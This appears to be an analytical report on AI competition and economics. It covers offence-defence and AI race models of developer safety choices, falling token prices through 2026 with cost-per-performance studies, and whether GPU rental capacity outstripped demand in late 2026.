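- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and half of the attacking missiles that get through hit the ship, ten missiles on each side produce one hit on average and 100 on each side produce ten. The defender cannot build a solid wall of missiles, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

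For software, the formula treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it, but many organisations install updates late. It also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. Defenders would plausibly benefit if both sides came to use similar AI tools, because they would tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They expect it to help defenders in the long run only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

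Pilz and colleagues left attacks with pathogens for later work, but they suspect that biology favours the attacker, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If so, a leading developer's better model would offer little protection.

### Why a smaller lead may mean less caution

The spread of capabilities may also affect how carefully the leading developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success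 at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the most capable team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

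s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. When e is 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance rises to 70 per cent. Halving the enmity then brings the chance back to 40 per cent.

Extra teams make the race closer. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ ÷ (n + 1), so with μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. These chances fall to 50 and 80 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a leader cuts corners when it knows that a rival is close behind.

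Cheaper AI matters in this model only if it shrinks the lead or brings in more teams. A lower token price for an existing AI model does neither directly, but it could make it cheaper for rivals to copy the leader's abilities by training on its outputs, or reduce the income that pays for the leader's research. Cheaper GPU time helps every developer train, so its effect on the lead is unclear.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. There is one winner, each team chooses its level of safety once, more safety always slows a team down, and customers never reward a safer product. The leader also uses its whole lead to be more cautious, because it would lose the prize in a disaster. A real company could instead use its lead to make a profit or get further ahead, and then protecting that lead would not improve safety.

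### Models in which rivals hold back

If companies can watch and respond to each other over time, close competition may have the opposite effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities exceed it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

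Consider two companies that are level with each other and with safety knowledge. If they race forever, their profits might grow by 10 per cent a year. If they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, profits might grow by 5 per cent. Keeping to the safe pace is worth at least as much to each of them if racing carries an effective disaster risk of 5 per cent a year or more, which is the growth they would give up. In general the condition is

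λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where λ is the effective annual risk from racing, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both companies race.

Companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other. When restraint holds, a company that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader advances only a chosen distance beyond safety knowledge and then waits. Two level companies can both pause, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a tie leads to no safety at all. Information also has the opposite effect from the one in that model. If companies can hide new capabilities for a time, each can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. However,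 the result covers only two companies, and cheaper development could bring in many more.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding competitors makes each of them race harder if total risk at a given pace of research does not depend on their number. In the main example, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure assumed from a published scenario. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4 per cent. The model's formula implies that developers following this rule would spend less than 0.1 per cent of their computing on capability research, compared with 50 per cent when racing, so the rule comes close to halting that research.

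Gan also finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Actual open releases come late and leave much of the research private, so they slow developers far less.

The model also applies to spare capacity, because research, safety work and customer service compete for the same chips. If developers move idle chips from customer service to research, raising research's share from 25 to 50 per cent, the same period shortens from 22.1 months to 18. The developers' payoffs exclude income from customers, so the model cannot show whether a price war would slow research by reducing that income.

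*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up. Diffusion could weaken this restraint by making the follower more capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum private risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference. If real developers behave similarly, a narrower gap could make followers more careful even as it puts pressure on the leader.

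### The case for wide access

Many people think that wide availability of capable AI is desirable, or at least something to plan for. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad range of defences, of which making models safe is only one, and they call societal resilience the most neglected. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

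Defenders need access because they have so much to protect. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the defender wins by covering nearly everything, which no small group of companies can do for every hospital and software maker. Suppose an attacker with a good model finds 50 of a system's 100 flaws. The attacker is left with 45 zero-days if the defender can find only ten flaws, but with five if cheap tools let the defender find 90. Restrictions that stop ordinary defenders but not well-funded attackers therefore make matters worse. Wide use can also reveal dangers that a developer's own tests missed.

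Restricting access has economic costs too. If competition among hosts pushed prices down to cost, they would serve many of the low-demand buyers whom the single seller in Bergemann and colleagues' model turns away. Exclusive control also gives a few companies or governments power over who may use AI and for what. Enforcing it against people who want to run a model on their own hardware could require intrusive surveillance. Anyone who fears the abuse of concentrated power has to weigh that danger against the danger from individual attackers.

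Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of AI's effects on society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI capability. New drugs, for example, still need years of clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers them. Similar obstacles could slow attackers who need laboratories, materials or accomplices, but they also slow defenders, who have to persuade managers, find money and replace old equipment. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

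The effect on safety therefore depends largely on whether attackers or defenders face greater obstacles, which varies with the type of attack. An attacker can use a newly found software flaw the same day, while a hospital may need months to install the fix. Someone with a design for a pathogen still has to make it, which gives DNA suppliers and others a chance to intervene, but if they fail, there may be no cure. Cheap access is easiest to justify where a good defence exists and defenders can adopt it quickly. Where neither is true, delaying the release of a model's parameters has a strong advantage, because a developer can end the delay at any time but cannot take back a published model.

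## What token price records show

Token prices have fallen in bursts since 2024, with some increases in between. The size of the fall depends on whether one measures list prices, the average price buyers paid, or the quality-adjusted price (the lowest price for a fixed level of performance).

### The cuts in order

The first price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their prices the same month. OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost $30 at its launch 14 months earlier. The company released GPT-4o at $5 in May and the smaller GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 in July, according to the price history in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*.

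Reasoning models then created a more expensive tier. *Prices Tumble*, a review of the 2024 cuts, notes that OpenAI introduced o1-preview that September at $15 for input and $60 for output. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a competing reasoning model, R1, at $0.55 for input, 96 per cent below o1's price. OpenAI still launched GPT-4.5 a month later at $75 for input and $150 for output.

Prices rose again in early 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at $5 and $30, double the price of GPT-5.4, but Vector Engineering Lab's *deepseek is back* reports that the new model needed about half as many tokens for the same tasks, which would leave the cost of a task roughly unchanged. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50, twice the price of its Opus models.

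Some price increases don't appear in the price list. The programmer Willison (2026), who keeps a public log of model prices, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 divides the same English document into 42 per cent more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did. The standard price per token stayed the same, so once an introductory discount ended, processing that document would cost 42 per cent more. For a Chinese version, the difference was 1 per cent.

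Chinese developers were already cutting prices by then. In late May, DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 per cent, about a month after releasing it. Vector Engineering Lab gives launch prices of $1.74 and $3.48, so an equal cut to both would bring them to about $0.44 and $0.87. Xiaomi followed with cuts of up to 99 per cent, and Tencent halved its price for MiniMax-M3, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026).

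Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes an unnamed technician who credits better technology for the lower prices and says V4 needs only 27 per cent of the computing its predecessor did. But V4 had that advantage from the start, so it doesn't explain why the same model became cheaper a month later. Another unnamed source says DeepSeek's prices are approaching the cost of electricity. That is more plausible for cached input, at 0.4 cents per million tokens, than for output, at 87 cents. Electricity came to 2 to 4 cents per million tokens in the earlier GPU example, and V4-Pro would have to run at less than a twentieth of the speed in that example for its electricity to cost 87 cents.

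On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its new range, by 80 per cent. It said another of its models had helped lower serving costs by 20 per cent by rewriting the software that runs on its GPUs. If that figure applies to Luna, OpenAI is now selling the model at a loss unless serving it originally cost at most a quarter of the launch price, which would have meant a margin of at least 75 per cent.

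By mid-August Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 and was advertising it as half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's moves to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. Half of Fable's price is $5 and $25, the same price that *better call sol the workhorse* gives for the previous Opus model in July. Opus's list price therefore hadn't changed, and its customers gained only better performance.

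The competition intensified in September. The table lists the main price changes in 2026, in dollars per million input and output tokens. Where a new model replaced an older one, the earlier price is the older model's.

| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2.50 / 15 | 5 / 30 | doubled |
| May | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.74 / 3.48 | about 0.44 / 0.87 | −75% |
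| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 | −80% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 25 | none |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 | 4 / 20 | −20% |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 | −50% |
| By October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 / 5 | 0.10 / 0.50 | −90% |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 / 15 | 2 / 10 | −33% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 | −20% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 | −20% |
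| December | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 2 / 10 | 4 / 20 | doubled |

The cheapest models had the largest price cuts, while the most capable ones became only a fifth cheaper. Google scheduled the December increase in advance, so the lower Gemini price was an introductory offer.

### What a fixed level of performance costs

A new model's list price is hard to compare with an old one's because the new model can usually do more. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI therefore tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a test. It did this for several scores on each of six tests, using a blend of input and output prices, and fitted a trend to each series.

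GPT-4, which cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher and cost $0.12. Those two prices imply a 27-fold fall each year. Epoch AI reports a 40-fold annual fall because its trend line starts at $53 and ends at $0.08.

Across all the tests and scores, prices fell at rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's fitted prices suggest that the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test fell most slowly. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, but that trend line is fitted to four models released over seven months, at $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12, so the 900-fold annual rate is extrapolated from less than a year of data. Epoch AI cautions that the steepest declines were recent and might not last.

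PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats another widely quoted figure, from Stanford's AI Index. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07, or just over 20-fold a year. Epoch AI's data include the same prices and dates.

### Paying for the whole task

A price per token can be misleading if newer models use more tokens. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 for an answer, while its successor costs $2 per million but uses 4,000. The token price has fallen by 80 per cent, but the cost of an answer has fallen by only 20 per cent, from 1 cent to 0.8 cents. Willison reproduces a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8,708 to run on a set of tests and GPT-6 Astra cost $5,324, even though Astra's list price was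 two and a half times as high.

*The Price of Progress*, a study by MIT researchers, calculates the cost of running each model through an entire test. It takes the lowest price on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, and multiplies it by Epoch AI's counts of the tokens used. The data sets range from 21 prices for 19 models, on the software-engineering test SWE-bench Verified, to 138 prices for 93 models, on GPQA Diamond.

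The study then fits this equation for each test:

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)) + β₂ × t + ε

Here Y is the model's score as a fraction, t is time in years and ε is the unexplained remainder. The ratio Y ÷ (1 − Y) gives more weight to gains near a perfect score. β₂ measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score. That cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, which is 5.3 if, for example, β₂ is −1.67.

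The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost:

| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the software data are too thin to rule out an increase. The study puts the overall trend at a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. It gives three reasons why this is lower than Epoch AI's estimate: it counts the extra tokens that newer models use, misses the early years when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and includes nearly ten times as many models per test.

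In both studies, prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. In the MIT data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The slower decline at the lower end may matter more to someone who needs only a simple model.

Meanwhile, the cost of running a test with the best model available rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models that set new records were larger and reasoned for longer. The range is wide partly because each test had only five to seven record-setting models. Users could therefore pay much less for last year's performance but had to pay more to always have the best. Much of the progress on GPQA Diamond accompanied higher spending, since holding the cost of the test constant roughly halves the yearly improvement in scores among best-value models.

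### Algorithms, hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress* uses data on open-weight models to estimate that better algorithms reduced costs roughly threefold a year. These models' costs fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Hardware of a given performance became about 30 per cent cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by that factor leaves yearly reductions of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which the paper attributes to algorithms. It counts better training data and more efficient model designs as part of algorithms.

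The study's estimate of how much competition squeezed margins is far less precise. The figure for all models is 1.2 times the figure for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times on AIME. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the effect of competition could be large or negligible.

The algorithmic estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. Among all open-weight models, rather than just the best-value ones, the cost of GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. The study suggests that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities that the test doesn't measure.

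The hardware figure also does not measure what hosts paid in rent. Latent Space described a 40 per cent yearly fall in H100 rents for an earlier period. Using that rate instead lowers the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 2.8. Falling rents could therefore explain some of what the study calls algorithmic progress, but probably not most of it.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* takes another approach and assigns GPUs almost no role. It models output as

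Q = A × f(K, L, E)

where K is GPU hardware, L is engineering work, E is energy and A is technology. Whatever the three inputs can't explain counts as technology. The paper puts this remainder at 103.7 per cent of the cost reduction and the contribution of GPUs at −0.9 per cent, but it does not set out how it arrived at these shares. Its data are also list prices, not costs, so a cut in a company's profit margin would look like better technology.

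That makes it hard to reconcile with the paper's other main finding, that competition became the driving force after May 2024. The evidence for a turning point comes from 60 prices, 16 before it and 44 after. The paper tested many possible dates and chose the one with the strongest result. The p-value of 0.005 is therefore too low, because the ordinary calculation assumes the date was chosen beforehand. July 2024 fits almost as well, and DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o both came out in May, so the date alone cannot identify a cause.

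The paper also argues that o1's high price reflected market power, since DeepSeek could sell reasoning for $0.55. DeepSeek's price is good evidence that reasoning need not cost $15, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's costs, because DeepSeek's model is unusually cheap to run. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

The MIT data end in November 2025 and the data in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* end in March 2026, so neither dataset covers the price cuts of summer 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes those cuts to cheaper open-weight models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A general surplus of computing capacity is an unlikely cause, because GPU rental prices were rising at the time.

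### The average price buyers paid

Silicon Data, which sells price data, publishes a daily average token price, weighted by how many tokens people use on each model. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this average peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 and had fallen 54 per cent, to just under $1, by 22 October. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* shows $0.65 on 21 November, 69 per cent below the peak. About 14 cents of the drop came in the final week.

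Most of the year's decline came from the summer onward. YipitData, another data company, found that the prices actually paid by the businesses and developers in its samples fell only 6 per cent between January and the end of May, after much steeper falls in late 2025.

The average token price depends heavily on how models are weighted. *LLM Token Expenditure Index* (Salas) describes Silicon Data's average as weighted by expenditure, but the company says it uses token volume. Weighting by expenditure gives expensive models much more influence. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) applies this method to list prices for popular models on OpenRouter, and its figure for 22 October was $5.11, up 9 per cent in a week. Dividing The Grid's total spending for that day by its total tokens gives only $1.14.

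Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, measures what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its broader AI spending data cover more than 70,000 firms, according to *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Reports differ on when Ramp's token price peaked and at what level. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the price had fallen 41 per cent, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. In October, Phillips reported a 48 per cent fall from a peak of $1.22 in late February, which implies a price of about $0.63.

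Neither gives a reason for the change, but the most likely explanation is a revision. Ramp updates its figures as late transactions arrive, which led it to raise one estimate of July spending by about 8 per cent. The two peaks differ by 6 per cent. A switch from monthly to weekly averages could also produce a higher and earlier peak. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the October price would still be 45 per cent below a peak of $1.15.

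Roytburg links a March rise in Anthropic's average price to the launch of Fable 5. Willison tested that model on its release day in June, so the March rise must have had another cause.

### Price cuts, cheaper models and cached tokens

Caching and switching to a cheaper model both lower the average price, but they can affect the customer's bill differently. Suppose a customer pays $2 for a million tokens, then starts using a software agent that adds four million cached tokens at 25 cents per million. The bill rises to $3, while the average price per million tokens falls from $2 to 60 cents. If the customer instead switched to a cheaper model, both the average price and the bill would fall, but the answers might be worse.

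Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that the decline in its index came partly from price cuts and partly from customers moving from frontier models to open-weight ones. Ramp's index helps separate these causes because it covers only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so moves to other companies' open-weight models cannot lower it directly. It still fell almost as much as Silicon Data's, with each measured from its own peak to October.

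Customers also switched to cheaper models from the same developer. Ramp found that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in early September. With prices unchanged, this shift would have lowered the average price by 9 per cent if the other models cost a quarter as much as frontier models, and by only 15 per cent if they were free. Over roughly the same period, the average price fell 38 per cent at OpenAI and 22 per cent at Anthropic, according to Roytburg. Unless OpenAI's customers switched far more than Ramp's customers overall, the shift explains less than half of OpenAI's decline. Price cuts, caching and switches within each group of models account for the rest.

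List prices confirm that many of the cuts were real. A business that kept using Luna with the same mix of tokens paid 80 per cent less from the end of July. The effect of caching is harder to measure. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that longer agent tasks were pulling down average prices because much of their input was cached, but he did not estimate the size of the effect.

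Caching can greatly reduce an individual user's costs. Willison published figures for part of a day's work with Fable 5, when its list price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The work used 57.6 million tokens read from the cache and about 1.1 million others, and cost roughly $83, an average of $1.41 per million tokens. Without caching, it would have cost about $600, or $10.21 per million.

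There is a similar gap between list prices and what large customers pay. Ramp's *ai token cost for businesses* reports an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, which has list prices of $5 for input and $30 for output. With OpenAI's 90 per cent discount on cached input, a business would pay that average if 2 per cent of its tokens were output and about 92 per cent of its input came from the cache. Other combinations would give the same average, so it isn't possible to tell from the average alone how much input was cached.

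Companies can also cut the cached price separately. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it lowered the main prices by 20 per cent but the cached price by 60 per cent, from $1 to $0.40. At these prices, the mix of tokens in Willison's example would cost about 48 per cent less. Someone who sends short questions with nothing to cache would save only 20 per cent.

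## Whether AI computing capacity exceeds demand

For most of 2026, customers competed for GPUs even though companies were installing them faster than ever. Clear signs of unsold supply appeared only in late November.

### The scale of building

At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft had just spent $37.5 billion in one quarter, and Oracle planned to spend about $50 billion in its financial year ending in May. If Microsoft kept up that pace, the five companies would spend roughly $700 billion in a year, though Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

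Chip sales are a more recent measure. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. It expects its total revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its 2028 financial year, which covers most of calendar 2027 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips from all makers would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

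The bank Nomura thinks SpaceX has replaced a hyperscaler as Nvidia's largest customer. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops the Grok models and rents out GPUs. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cites Nomura's forecast that SpaceX will take 20 to 40 per cent of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks in 2027.

These companies fear having too little capacity more than having too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that underinvesting was much riskier than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be better than being late to superintelligence. A cautious company might agree if, for example, a GPU costs $2 an hour to own and rents for $10. The company would lose $2 an hour on each idle GPU, but $8 an hour in profit for each GPU it was short. To maximise its average profit at that rent, it should add GPUs until the chance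 that it has enough is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80 per cent, which means it will usually have some to spare. If several companies hope to serve the same customers, their combined planned capacity may greatly exceed what those customers need.

### Earlier surpluses

The H100 market has already had one glut. In 2023, companies reserved H100s at prices as high as $8 an hour. By late 2024, some had more time than they needed and were reselling it. Latent Space found offers near $2 an hour, which was still above Patel and Nishball's estimate of the full cost.

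China's surplus was more severe. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Many owners had little experience and had built for training in remote regions with cheap electricity. But demand was shifting towards inference, which works better close to users. Leading Chinese developers were still short of advanced chips while other machines sat idle.

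### What GPUs rented for in 2026

Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs had sold out, and by the following spring customers had booked capacity months ahead. Rents for newer chips then rose steeply in the autumn. According to Parekh, B200 rents have risen 48 per cent since late August.

The table gives hourly GPU rents around the autumn peak. The figures for 23 November come from Ornn's index of completed deals, as reported in SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls in that report. The last column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

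| GPU | Autumn peak | 23 November | 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | not reported | not reported | $2.95 |
| H200 | about $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | $6.88 |
| B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | $9.52 |
| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | $10.85 |

The H100, the oldest of the four chips, had a transaction price of $2.74 on 16 October, so its price seems to have risen while prices for the newer chips were falling from their peaks.

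Small movements in these figures mean little. EconoTimes reports that the H200 gained 14.7 per cent in the week to 28 November, which implies a price of $6.00 on the 21st, but Ornn's figure two days later was $6.53. The H200 also costs more than twice as much as the H100, which is odd because it has the same processor with more and faster memory. That memory may be unusually valuable for large models, or the two prices may come from different kinds of deal.

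Even for the same chip, price measures can differ. In mid-October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53, 29 per cent above the transaction price. According to EconoTimes, the transaction index gives more weight to large rentals and adjusts unusual prices, while the advertised figure is a median of 36 listings from 34 providers. Public listings leave out the discounts that large customers usually negotiate, and an overpriced offer can stay listed for weeks because nobody accepts it. Advertised rates are therefore a poor guide to what most GPUs rent for, although a widening gap between the two measures could be an early sign of weak demand.

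东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 per cent since its launch. Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased use so much that demand for computing rose.

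Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes the best renewals, not typical ones. Nvidia's B300 figure is compatible with Ornn's. If the rent was 60 per cent above the launch price at its October peak, a 24 per cent fall would still leave it about 22 per cent above launch. The evidence on cloud capacity is thinner. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes cloud providers as fully loaded, but the longer account includes only a question in which an analyst assumes that demand still exceeds supply.

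### The reversal in late November

A week after the call, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs that prices were cooling more broadly. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic and Google already paid about that much for large clusters, so small customers no longer paid extra for scarce supply. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for large training clusters were still rising.

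SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to others at about $5 an hour each, 23 per cent below Ornn's price. Parekh describes Anthropic as handing the chips back, but they were not available to new tenants until early 2027, so they may still have been in use in November. At SpaceX's price they would earn about $180 million a month, a small part of Anthropic's total payments to SpaceX, which were due to reach $3.1 billion a month in December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic may be giving the H200s up only because it prefers newer chips.

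A much larger amount is in doubt. IT之家 also reports that an Anthropic executive told analysts the company's agreement with SpaceX would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him the agreement would very probably continue and that it wanted far more capacity. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, and either outcome seems possible because Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

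The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". On 1 December, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relayed its report that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the inference host Featherless AI, reported leasing B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20 per cent below October's average rent.

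Long-term rents can fall much further than hourly ones even if there is no large surplus today. Suppose a three-year lease costs the average hourly rent that people expect over its life. If they expect $10 every year, the lease costs $10 an hour. If their expectations change to $9, $6 and $4 for the three years, it costs $6.33. The first year's rent has fallen by 10 per cent, but the lease price has fallen by 37 per cent. The November figures are similar, with the B200's hourly price down 9 per cent, which suggests that renters expected plentiful supply in 2027 and 2028, when many more chips are due to arrive.

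Some capacity was also already unused. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from early December, cites brokers who said some AI startups had committed to too many servers and were quietly trying to pass them on. The brokers' accounts do not establish how many servers were involved, but they suggest that some of the scarcity earlier in the year came from companies reserving more than they used.

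### Export rules, credit, power and training

A new American rule may explain part of the reversal. It stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, so sellers can redirect chips to American customers. EconoTimes reports that the same restrictions could delay new models from the Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot. If so, the rule has moved some of the shortage to China, and falling chip rents in America make any worldwide surplus look larger than it is.

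Tighter credit affects both demand and supply. Startups that rent GPUs with investors' money need fewer of them when they can raise less, and owners with large debts may cut prices to find tenants quickly. Over time, expensive loans also discourage new construction, which supports rents. Nvidia already asks some customers with weak credit whether anyone has agreed to rent the capacity they plan to build. It has also promised to guarantee up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts, so some future demand depends on Nvidia's support.

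A shortage of power and buildings could leave servers unsold while working GPUs remain scarce, because servers can't run without them. Kress named land, power and buildings when an analyst asked how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. But a shortage of buildings should raise rents for GPUs that are already running, so it cannot by itself explain why those rents fell. Faster installation might explain the fall, because it lets new supply reach the market sooner. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation needed.

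Chips bought for training can also become spare when they don't suit their owner's plans. SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). But a developer that needs tens of thousands of closely linked GPUs cannot assemble them from small clusters in different cities. This would explain how rents for small clusters could fall while large ones became more expensive, if Musk's account is right.

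### Busy machines can lose money

There can be overcapacity even when every chip is in use. A company that leased a B300 at October's peak of $14.30 an hour and now sublets it for $10.87 loses $3.43 an hour even if the chip runs constantly. Similarly, if GPUs cost $3 an hour to own and customers will rent all of them only at $2, there is overcapacity even though none are idle, because owners lose $1 an hour on each. Conversely, an owner whose GPUs cost $3 an hour and rent for $10 makes a healthy profit with half of them idle.

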